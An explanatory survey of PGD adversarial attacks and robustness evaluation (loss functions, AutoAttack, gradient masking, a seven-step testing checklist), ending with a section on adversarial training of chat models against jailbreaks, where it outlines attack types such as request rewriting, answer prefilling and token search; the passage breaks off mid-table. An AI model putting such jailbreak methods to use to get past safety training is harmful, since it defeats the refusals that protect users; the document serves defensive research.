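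Yu and Xu found that neural level sets, a CIFAR-10 defence, had gaps mostly in the thousands. Its accuracy was 79.12% after 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy, but 40.07% with the margin loss, which has no exponentials. Double precision would not have helped, because it fails in the same way once the gap exceeds about 744.

The paper's own loss, MIFPE, divides all the scores by the gap Δ before computing the cross-entropy, so the gap becomes 1. The attack treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. MIFPE gave 40.06% on the same defence, which is no real improvement on the margin loss.

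MIFPE was also a stronger attack on networks whose gaps were too small to cause this failure. The TRADES network had gaps below 10, and its accuracy was 55.21% under cross-entropy, 53.94% under the margin loss and 53.22% under MIFPE. The best attack result for this network on RobustBench was 53.08%, from a combination of attacks that used at least 4,900 iterations.

Yu and Xu attribute this gain to smaller rounding errors in the gradient, but their own test of higher precision makes that doubtful. Double precision makes rounding errors hundreds of millions of times smaller, yet it hardly changed robust accuracy under ordinary PGD.

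A more likely explanation is that MIFPE changes how much weight the attack gives each wrong label. Suppose the correct label scores 5.0 and two wrong labels score 4.9 and 3.9. Cross-entropy gives the higher-scoring wrong label 2.7 times the weight of the other. MIFPE multiplies the scores by ten, which raises the ratio to about 22,000, so the attack concentrates on the label it is closest to reaching. This would fit another observation by Yu and Xu, that on images where only MIFPE succeeded, the cross-entropy attack quickly came close to an error and then stalled.

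### Testing a million images

The total cost of a test also depends on how many images it covers. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* introduces the Probability Margin Attack (PMA) for large tests. Its loss is the highest wrong probability minus the correct one, p_max − p_y, and the gradient of this loss combines two others:

p_y · ∇(−ln p_y) + p_max · ∇(ln p_max)

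The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient, which moves the image away from the correct label in any useful direction. The second term moves the image towards the most likely wrong label, and gains weight as that label becomes more probable. For 25 of its 100 steps, PMA uses only one of the two probabilities, and for the other 75 it uses the difference between them.

On 29 robust networks, PMA's estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's. On one ImageNet network, PMA took 718 seconds, 100-step PGD with cross-entropy took 766, and AutoAttack took 22,328. Combining PMA with a targeted version of Auto-PGD gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 networks, by at most 0.15 points, and took about a quarter of the time.

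They then used PMA to attack five ImageNet networks on a million captioned pictures from the web. These pictures have no ImageNet labels, so an attack counted as successful if it changed the network's original prediction. More than 59% of predictions had survived the attack on the standard ImageNet test images, but fewer than 19% did on the web pictures. This is weak evidence that the networks are less robust than they seemed, because many of the pictures may not belong to any ImageNet class, and uncertain predictions are easy to change.

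A test on a million pictures isn't always necessary. A random sample of 10,000 gives a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points for a result near 17%. The researchers used such a sample for AutoAttack because they estimated that the full test would take several months. On one network, 16.54% of predictions stayed correct under AutoAttack, 16.64% under PMA and 22.24% under PGD with cross-entropy. Using cross-entropy, the weaker loss, caused an error about eight times the sampling margin, so a better attack on 10,000 pictures would be more informative than PGD with cross-entropy on a million.

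### Changing the loss partway through

Since no loss is best on every network, an attack can use more than one in the same run. Antoniou and colleagues divided 100 steps equally between cross-entropy and the margin loss, without restarting when the loss changed. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under attack was 47.14% with cross-entropy alone, 46.62% with the margin loss alone and 44.56% with both. Combining cross-entropy with at least one other loss beat the corresponding single losses on all 25 networks they tested.

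Much of this gain comes simply from trying two losses. When Antoniou and colleagues instead ran 50 steps with each loss separately and kept the better result for each image, accuracy on the same network was 44.81%. Across the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, continuing from the same point was better than separate runs by an average of 0.28 points. Starting with cross-entropy also gave better results than ending with it.

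Al-Najjar and Jelasity found that cross-entropy helps even if Auto-PGD uses it only for the initial gradient and DLR for the rest. Auto-PGD's first step is twice the budget, which is enough to move any colour value to the edge of its allowed range. This may be why the first direction matters so much. Their improved version, A+, also uses a few early steps to push the image away from the label the model ranks tenth.

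The table compares these attacks at a budget of 8/255 on one of the CIFAR-10 networks that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained on generated images. The figure of 900 steps is for the usual nine target labels.

| Attack | Steps per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 70.31% |
| PGD, margin loss | 100 | 68.22% |
| PGD, MIFPE | 100 | 67.51% |
| PGD, alternating losses | 100 | 67.46% |
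| Auto-PGD, A+ | 100 | 67.44% |
| PMA | 100 | 67.33% |
| AutoAttack | 4,900 | 67.31% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 900 | 67.29% |

A better loss lowers robust accuracy by up to three points without extra steps, which brings a 100-step attack almost level with AutoAttack. The last six rows differ too little to rank those attacks, especially because the results come from two papers. The differences also vary between datasets. A+ came within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in this table but was 0.7 points behind it on SVHN.

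### Stopping at the first error

Chiang and colleagues end each run of the attack as soon as the network misclassifies the image. Stopping then doesn't change the measured robust accuracy, because the image already counts as an error. The check adds almost no computation, since the forward pass for the next step already gives the network's prediction.

Stopping the attack on each image once that image is broken saves more computation on models that are easier to break. Suppose a 100-step attack breaks 500 of 1,000 images after an average of five steps each. It computes 52,500 gradients instead of 100,000, nearly all of them for the images it fails to break. If it broke all 1,000 images that quickly, it would need only 5,000. On Mądry's MNIST network, 89.3% of the images survive all 2,000 gradients, so stopping early could save at most 10.7% of the computation. Doldo and colleagues' rule,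 which stops PGD when it starts to repeat itself, can save more on such a network because it applies to the images that survive.

The running times that Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured fit this pattern. On every dataset, targeted Auto-PGD with nine target labels took less than the expected nine times as long as the untargeted version with DLR, and the ratio was lower for less robust networks. The table gives their results for networks of the same design.

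| Dataset and norm | Robust accuracy | Targeted time ÷ untargeted time |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 83.6% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 67.3% | 7.0 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 64.0% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38.8% | 5.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 31.3% | 5.1 |

This is what one would expect if the software drops an image once the attack succeeds for one of the labels.

Stopping early has a different effect in training, because the inner maximisation is meant to find the highest loss, not just an error. Suppose seven steps of PGD raise the loss on an image to 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.3 and 2.5, and the model first misclassifies it at the third step. Stopping there saves four gradient computations, but the model then trains on an example with a loss of 1.0 instead of 2.5. The correct label's probability is 0.37 on the weaker example and 0.08 on the stronger one. The training update pushes the correct label's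 score up in proportion to one minus this probability, so the push is about 30% weaker with early stopping.

A developer who takes an attack from a testing library should check whether it stops at the first error. Otherwise, the model may train on weaker examples than the number of steps suggests. Weaker examples can be useful, and friendly adversarial training produces them on purpose. WITCHcraft also stops at the first error. Chiang and colleagues hoped it would reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, but they tested it only on networks that were already trained. Training with their published algorithm would change both the step sizes and the stopping point, so a comparison with ordinary PGD training would need to separate the two effects.

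## Testing a defence when PGD may be too weak

Most of the networks in the previous section were adversarially trained and had useful gradients, so different attacks usually gave results within a few percentage points of each other. On some other defences, PGD fools the model on hardly any images while another attack fools it on nearly all of them. Extra steps and restarts may not close this gap, so an evaluator also has to check whether PGD could attack the model at all.

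### How a defence can mask its gradients

Under gradient masking, PGD can no longer use the gradient to find which way to change each pixel. It then stays where it started or moves in no consistent direction, and the evaluator counts the image as robust even though adversarial examples still exist within the budget.

PGD can be too weak when a defence includes a processing step that has no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. A value of 117 becomes 128, and so do 116 and 118, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the pixel. But lowering the value to 111, which is within a budget of 8 levels, would make it round to 96 instead, changing the classifier's input by 32 levels.

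Developers can introduce such a step by accident. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues describe a defence that applied an exponential and then a logarithm to its outputs. The two cancel in exact arithmetic, but on a computer they made the gradients unstable. Removing both operations was enough to break the defence.

Randomness in a model can also weaken PGD. If the model resizes each image at random before classifying it, the gradient changes on every pass, and a step that raises the loss for one size may lower it for the next.

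Some defences instead run the image through a network many times to clean it up. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) compares this to a single extremely deep network, in which the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow too large to use.

Very confident outputs can also mask gradients. As the previous section explained, PGD failed on neural level sets because rounding made the gradient of the cross-entropy loss exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, divided that network's scores by a constant, which cannot change any prediction but made PGD far more effective.

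### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences that a major machine learning conference, ICLR, had accepted in 2018. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. They used a different technique for each cause:

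- For a step without a useful gradient, the attack runs the defence unchanged on the forward pass but substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass. With the rounding defence, it would compute the gradient at the rounded image and apply it directly to the original pixels.
- For a random defence, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT).
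- For a long clean-up process, the attack searches only among images that the process would leave unchanged, so it doesn't need a gradient through the process.

Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that record which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a published accuracy under attack of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, while Mądry's adversarially trained network, which has no encoding, kept 47% in their tests. The encoding had made adversarial training less effective because the network had trained against a weak attack designed for the encoding.

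The developers' own results suggested that their white-box attack was too weak. It reduced accuracy only to 80%, while adversarial examples made on another model reduced it to 67%. With full access to the defended model, the white-box attack should have been at least as strong.

Another of the nine defences randomly resized and padded ImageNet images. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack covering more of the random patterns as "computationally impossible". An attack using EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though the researchers counted an attack on an image as successful only if the model misclassified it ten times out of ten.

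The two defences that did not mask their gradients both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of either below the claimed level, although the claimed accuracy of the weaker one was only 16% at half the usual perturbation budget.

### Adversarial logit pairing

A defence can also defeat a short PGD run while remaining vulnerable to a longer one. *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, the source of the early ImageNet training run on 53 machines, proposed training a network to give similar scores to an image and its adversarial version. (These scores, before conversion to probabilities, are called logits.) The training loss is:

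L(θ, x, y) + λ · D(z(x), z(x + δ*))

Here z(x) is the list of scores for image x, δ* is the perturbation that the attack found, D measures the distance between the two lists, and λ sets the weight given to that distance.

The published accuracy on ImageNet was 27.9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for Mądry's method. These figures are for targeted attacks, which try to produce a particular wrong label.

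Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the network that the defence's developers had released. Raising PGD from 20 steps to 100 in the developers' test code lowered accuracy substantially. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label for 98.6% of the images. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

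The attack was standard PGD run for more steps. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing sometimes made the loss bumpier and lower near the original image. PGD took longer to raise the loss in these regions than on an ordinary network, but it usually succeeded. At 16/255, the accuracy of both networks was roughly zero.

Engstrom and colleagues point to two differences between logit pairing and Mądry's training. Logit pairing includes the loss on unaltered images, and its training attack tries to produce a particular wrong label instead of maximizing the loss. The loss on unaltered images is unlikely to be the main problem, because TRADES includes it too and has held up well in later tests. The targeted attack is a more plausible cause, but no experiment in the paper separates the effects of the two differences.

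The developers accepted the result for the released network but said their published figures came from other, unreleased networks. The new test therefore shows that the released network isn't robust, but it doesn't directly check the 27.9% figure.

### AutoAttack's version of PGD

Logit pairing looked robust because its evaluators chose too few steps. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, leaves the evaluator no such settings to choose. It runs four attacks in order, and each one tries only the images that the earlier attacks failed to break:

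1. Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also with nine target labels.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

APGD starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these is true:

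- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last check, and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since then.

After halving the step size, APGD continues from the point with the highest loss so far. With a budget of 8 levels, it begins with a step size of 16 levels. If it halves the step size at each of the first five checks, the step size is half a level after iteration 80. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, so the attack changes direction less abruptly.

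APGD's rule for halving the step size deals with the cycles that can trap ordinary PGD. In the earlier two-variable example, PGD alternated between two points, so only half its steps raised the loss. This is below the rule's 75% threshold, so APGD would halve the step size at the next check.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. The table gives average robust accuracy for APGD and for the version of PGD that most often did best.

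| Loss | PGD, fixed step size | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The automatic step size lowered accuracy by one or two points, and changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by four or five. APGD did worse than PGD mainly on models with masked gradients, where a constant step size of 2ε worked best.

The DLR loss is the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If the correct label scores 10 and the next two labels score 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.4 but makes the gradient of the cross-entropy vanish. The targeted version uses the chosen wrong label's score in the margin and replaces the third-highest score with the average of the third- and fourth-highest.

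### Why AutoAttack needs four attacks

Each attack in AutoAttack falls well short of the best one on some model. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD left accuracy at 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss but reduced it to 0.00% with the targeted DLR loss. Targeted APGD was the most reliable of the four attacks, never leaving accuracy more than 12 points higher than the best single attack did. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

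FAB searches differently from APGD, so it can break images that APGD misses. Square Attack can work where gradients are useless, and it was the strongest or joint strongest attack on all nine MNIST models.

### Published results under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, it was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which the model's developers had obtained using PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

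The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or 0.031.

| Defence | Published | AutoAttack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry) | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.00 |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 3.35 |
| FGSM from a random start | 46.06% | 43.21% | 2.85 |
| Free training | 46.19% | 41.47% | 4.72 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.93% | 39.97 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 18.50% | 33.90 |

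PGD training and its close relatives lost only three to five points. On the published figures, bilateral adversarial training beat Mądry's network by about 20 points, but under AutoAttack it was 17 points behind. This also weakens the earlier finding that training with a budget of 4 levels gave the best robustness at 8, because that finding came from bilateral training and relied on PGD tests.

A large drop can reflect a weak original test as well as a weak defence, so the AutoAttack column is a better basis for comparing defences than the drops. Its figures are still only upper bounds on robust accuracy, although they can be tight. For one MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%.

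Croce and Hein also tested nine models with random components, averaging 20 gradients at each APGD step. All nine had lower accuracy than published, seven of them by more than 10 points.

### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench, the public ranking mentioned earlier, accepts only models that AutoAttack can test reliably. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set three conditions for a model:

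- its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero;
- it always gives the same output for the same input;
- it doesn't run an optimisation loop to make a prediction.

These rules are designed to exclude the usual ways of masking gradients. Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside the rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness, but they know of no standard test that works across such defences.

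RobustBench runs AutoAttack itself instead of relying on developers' figures. It also invites other researchers to attack the models and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. When the paper appeared, this figure was 66.56% for the leading CIFAR-10 model, compared with 66.58% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added this warning after testing k-winners-take-all, a defence that met all three conditions but whose robustness AutoAttack still overestimated.

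### Attacks written for one defence

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, making the loss jump. Its developers intended these jumps to make gradients useless to an attacker. The table shows how the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as the tests improved.

| Test | Robust accuracy |
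|---|---|
| Published evaluation | 52.4% |
| AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, 30 restarts | 7.40% |
| Adaptive attack | 0.16% |

The adaptive attack comes from Tramèr and colleagues. They give 50.0% as the published figure for the network they tested, so that network may not be the one in the other rows. They first ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss fluctuate instead of rising steadily. PGD seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. Plots of the loss near individual images showed flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%.

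The gradient at the current point describes only the flat region around it, so the researchers estimated an average gradient over a wider area. They used 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image. The network was also adversarially trained, so here too the added defence made that training less effective.

Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences. Nearly all the defences' developers had already tried adaptive attacks, but they often reused one that had broken an earlier defence. The researchers chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the results don't show what share of all defences would fail.

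Some defences don't fit AutoAttack's definition of success. One of the 13 adds noise to an image and rejects the image as adversarial if the scores change too much. It could detect both PGD examples, which tend to have unusually high confidence, and C&W examples, which are so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes their label.

The adaptive attack instead picked an unaltered image from another class and used PGD to match its scores:

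minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²

Here x′ is the adversarial image and x_t is the unaltered one. The developers had reported detecting 71.4% of adversarial examples, but their defence detected only 17% of the images from this attack, or 10% in a version with more kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the defence detected none.

No single method would have broken all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Automation can still improve the standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automatically combines attacks, using those in AutoAttack as building blocks. But such a search wouldn't produce the score-matching objective above unless someone had included it among the building blocks. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence.

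### Which attacks an evaluator can leave out

*Less Is More?*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, measured what each part of AutoAttack contributes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using three ordinary robust networks and one that uses k-winners-take-all. The table shows the percentage of images broken at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 as they added each attack. The time is for network A, which Wang, Pang and colleagues trained on generated images.

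| Attacks so far | Network A | Network B | Network C | k-winners-take-all | Seconds, network A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 64.3 | 74 |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 556 |
| + FAB | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 75.6 | 1,258 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 86.5 | 2,449 |

On the three ordinary networks, FAB and Square Attack together broke at most one more image but took about three-quarters of the total running time. On the fourth network, Square Attack added almost 11 points. Melis and colleagues recommend using only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and the full set where an evaluator suspects masking.

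An evaluator may not know in advance whether a model masks its gradients. To check with little computation, the evaluator can run Square Attack on a sample of the images that survive APGD. On the k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack broke about 45% of the survivors, so even 100 images would have revealed the masking. A sample that small could miss milder masking, and a final claim of robustness still requires the full test.

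The experiment also bears on the difference between BIM and PGD, because Melis and colleagues ran the attacks with and without random starts. With cross-entropy loss, the random start changed the share of broken images by at most 0.3 points on the ordinary networks and raised it by 1.3 points on the k-winners-take-all network.

### What the path of an attack can show

Robust accuracy measures only whether PGD succeeded. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded what happened at each of 20 PGD steps, using a small network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Durgule trained one copy of the network on unaltered images and two others with PGD at different budgets.

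| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The loss rose similarly on the two PGD-trained networks, and Durgule concludes that a loss curve is a poor guide to robustness. But the published curves are for ε = 0.1, where the two networks have similar robust accuracy, so one would expect similar curves. The 60-point gap appears only at ε = 0.2.

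Durgule found it more informative to look at the step at which each image first fails. This measure has the same limitation, because at ε = 0.1 about 85% of the images one network originally classified correctly survive the full attack, as do 89% of the other's. It is more useful for checking whether the attack ran long enough.

The gradients differed more. At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. A cosine as low as 0.20 means the gradient changes direction quickly, which can make PGD less reliable. Durgule used only PGD, so part of the 68.24% may come from gradient masking. AutoAttack or a gradient-free attack could show whether it does.

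### Testing a defence in seven steps

The following order starts with the cheaper checks. Each step has a warning sign that the test so far may have overestimated robustness.

1. State the threat model, including the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. Be suspicious of a claim that holds only if the attacker doesn't know how the defence works, or gives up after a few hundred steps.

2. Run PGD with several restarts, using both cross-entropy and a margin loss, until more steps no longer lower accuracy. A one-step attack should never beat it. If FGSM breaks more images than PGD, or the loss fluctuates instead of rising, PGD is probably getting stuck.

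3. Vary ε and draw the robustness curve. The warning sign is a curve that rises, or levels off above zero. For one of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, the developers' attacks had failed to bring MNIST accuracy to zero even at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey.

4. Run AutoAttack and look at the result of each attack as well as the total. Masking is likely if APGD does far better with DLR than with cross-entropy, or if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points at the end.

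5. Run a gradient-free attack for longer, such as Square Attack with 30 restarts, and try adversarial examples from a similar model. If either does better than PGD, the gradients are probably misleading. Athalye and colleagues also suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget, which shouldn't break an image that PGD couldn't.

6. Write an adaptive attack. Find every part of the defence that has no useful gradient, behaves randomly or rejects inputs, and change the attack to deal with it. The loss should rise only as the attack gets closer to success. It is a bad sign if the developers took their adaptive attack unchanged from another paper, or if the defence does worse than adversarial training alone.

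7. Report the worst case for each image, counting it as robust only if it survived every attack in the previous steps. An average over attacks can hide a complete failure. If three attacks each break a different third of the images, average accuracy is 67%, but the model has no robust images left.

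## PGD in the adversarial training of language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. An adversarial example for such a model, often called a jailbreak, is a harmful request that an attacker has altered so that the model complies. Adversarial training teaches the model to refuse these altered requests too. PGD can't produce them directly because it makes small changes to numbers, and a written request is made of text.

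### No small step between words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token can't be changed slightly, the way a colour value can go from 120 to 121, so an attack has to replace it with a different token. The attack can use the gradient to pick replacements that might help, but it has to try them to see whether they do. It can't try every combination, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a request.

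Training on discrete attacks, which change the text itself, is very slow. R2D2, an early method, searches for tokens to append to each request. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count 2,565 forward and five backward passes per example for R2D2. PGD with ten steps takes ten of each.

The perturbation budget is also harder to define for text, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word without changing the meaning.

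### Attacks through the image

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. Their image input consists of colour values, so PGD can attack these models much as it attacks a classifier, by changing the image to raise the loss on the model's answer.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) tested two open models this way on 500 questions from VQA v2, a standard set of questions about photographs. They used 5 to 30 steps, depending on the ℓ∞ budget.

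| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

These figures are probably far above the models' true robust accuracy. Both robustness curves suggest a weak attack, because Llama's rises between 8/255 and 128/255, and LLaVA's is still above 50% at 255/255, where the attacker can use any picture. Lenient scoring may explain part of this. An answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer, so a long wrong answer that included "no" could pass.

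Another test of LLaVA gave much lower accuracy. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), a version with an adversarially trained image encoder scored 31.3% on VQA v2 at 4/255 and 22.4% at 8/255. The undefended LLaVA tested by Fox and colleagues scored 79.0% at 8/255. The scoring and the exact models may differ, but the most likely reason for such a large gap is that Fox and colleagues used a weaker attack.

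Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama is the more robust model because it lost less accuracy at large perturbation budgets. But at 8/255 it lost 9.8 points to LLaVA's 8.4, and its accuracy was lower at every budget. Its score on unaltered images was far below the 75.2% reported by its developer, Meta. The researchers attribute this gap mainly to their own set-up, such as the format of the prompts, so the comparison is weak evidence about either model.

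Ordinary PGD training still works for the image encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes training an encoder with three steps of PGD at 4/255. In *Double Visual Defense*, a targeted attack with 5,000 steps of Auto-PGD at 4/255 succeeded against ordinary LLaVA but failed against every version with a robust encoder.

### PGD on word embeddings

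A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that later layers process. PGD can change these numbers by small amounts. Xhonneux and colleagues used this in continuous adversarial training (CAT). Write E(x) for the embeddings of a harmful request x, and δᵢ for the change to the embedding of token i. The attack looks for the perturbation that makes a chosen harmful reply most likely:

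δ* = argmax over δ of log p(harmful reply | E(x) + δ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token

Training then minimises the sum of three terms, averaged over the data:

- −log p(safe reply | E(x) + δ*), which makes a refusal more likely under attack;
- log p(harmful reply | E(x) + δ*), which makes the harmful reply less likely;
- −log p(good reply | ordinary request), which keeps the model useful.

If the safe reply has a probability of 0.2 under attack and the harmful one 0.1, the first two terms are 1.61 and −2.30. The second has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing it long after the probability of the harmful reply had become negligible. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore greatly reduce the effect of either term once it passes a cut-off.

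They used ten steps and set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token's embedding, depending on the model. A perturbation this small can't turn one token into another. Two embeddings of equal length at right angles to each other are 1.41 times that length apart, which is 28 times an ε of 5%. The perturbed embeddings therefore rarely match any real text, and robustness to them doesn't guarantee robustness to a rewritten request.

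The robustness from CAT partly carried over to discrete attacks. All the tested models became more robust on average to three such attacks, although two models often still complied when another language model had rewritten the request. A variant called CAPO, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour instead of using ordinary requests, made one small model resist every attack in the main test. Fine-tuning with CAPO but without the attack gave no improvement, so the perturbations were necessary. Training with a single attack step was about as effective as training with ten, but gave a slightly worse balance between robustness and usefulness.

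Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a discrete attack, and suggest that the embedding attack, which takes less compute, could be used in place of the discrete one. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points, all from versions of the same model, which is too few to show that the relationship holds for other models or attacks.

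### How much computation it saves

The saving over discrete training depends heavily on whether it is measured in passes or dollars. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 took 299 times as many passes as CAPO. *MixAT* (2025), a later comparison of training methods, estimates that training a seven-billion-parameter model costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT, a ratio of about ten.

Part of the difference probably arises because nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward passes, which take less time than backward passes and can run in large batches. The runs also differ in length and hardware. A developer with a fixed budget should compare running times or prices, because comparing the number of passes would overstate the saving.

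### PGD on hidden activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) suggests that later layers represent more abstract features, so perturbing activations there during training may remove a harmful behaviour more thoroughly.

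If f is the part of the model before the perturbation and g is the part after it, the two halves of training are:

- the attack chooses δ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful reply);
- training changes the parameters to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), safe reply).

Sheshadri and colleagues found the perturbations with PGD under an ℓ2 limit. They perturbed four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own limit, and only at the token positions of the request. When they instead trained against an attack that steered the model away from the safe reply but not toward a particular harmful one, the model was about as robust to some attacks and much less robust to others.

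The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. The last column combines refusal training with PGD on both embeddings and activations.

| Measure | Undefended | Refusal training | With PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that rewrite the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacks that supply the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Attacks that search for added tokens | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
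| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

PGD reduced the success of each attack by half or more, but it also lowered the knowledge test score by 2.6 points. The experiment did not test PGD on embeddings alone, so it can't show how much the activations contributed. On Llama 2, the combined method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure, with about 1/700 as many passes and 1/36 of the GPU time.

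Other researchers have had trouble reproducing these gains. *MixAT* reports that the released Llama 3 model complied with 40.0% of harmful requests under at least one of several attacks, while a model the researchers trained themselves with the public code complied with 67.5%. On Zephyr-7B, they found no settings that gave good robustness without a large loss of usefulness.

### Continuous, discrete and mixed training

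The comparison in *MixAT* gives little evidence that discrete training has an advantage. We would expect one if the strongest attack were the best one to train on, because discrete training uses altered requests that an attacker could really send. *MixAT* tests each model on 40 harmful requests with seven methods, including sending the request unaltered. It counts how many requests succeed with at least one method, which is the worst case for each request.

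The table shows results for Zephyr-7B. The first three columns of figures give the share of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better. The fourth gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered in a test for excessive refusal.

| Training examples | Paraphrase | Token search | At least one attack | Harmless answered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% | – |
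| Token search (R2D2) | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
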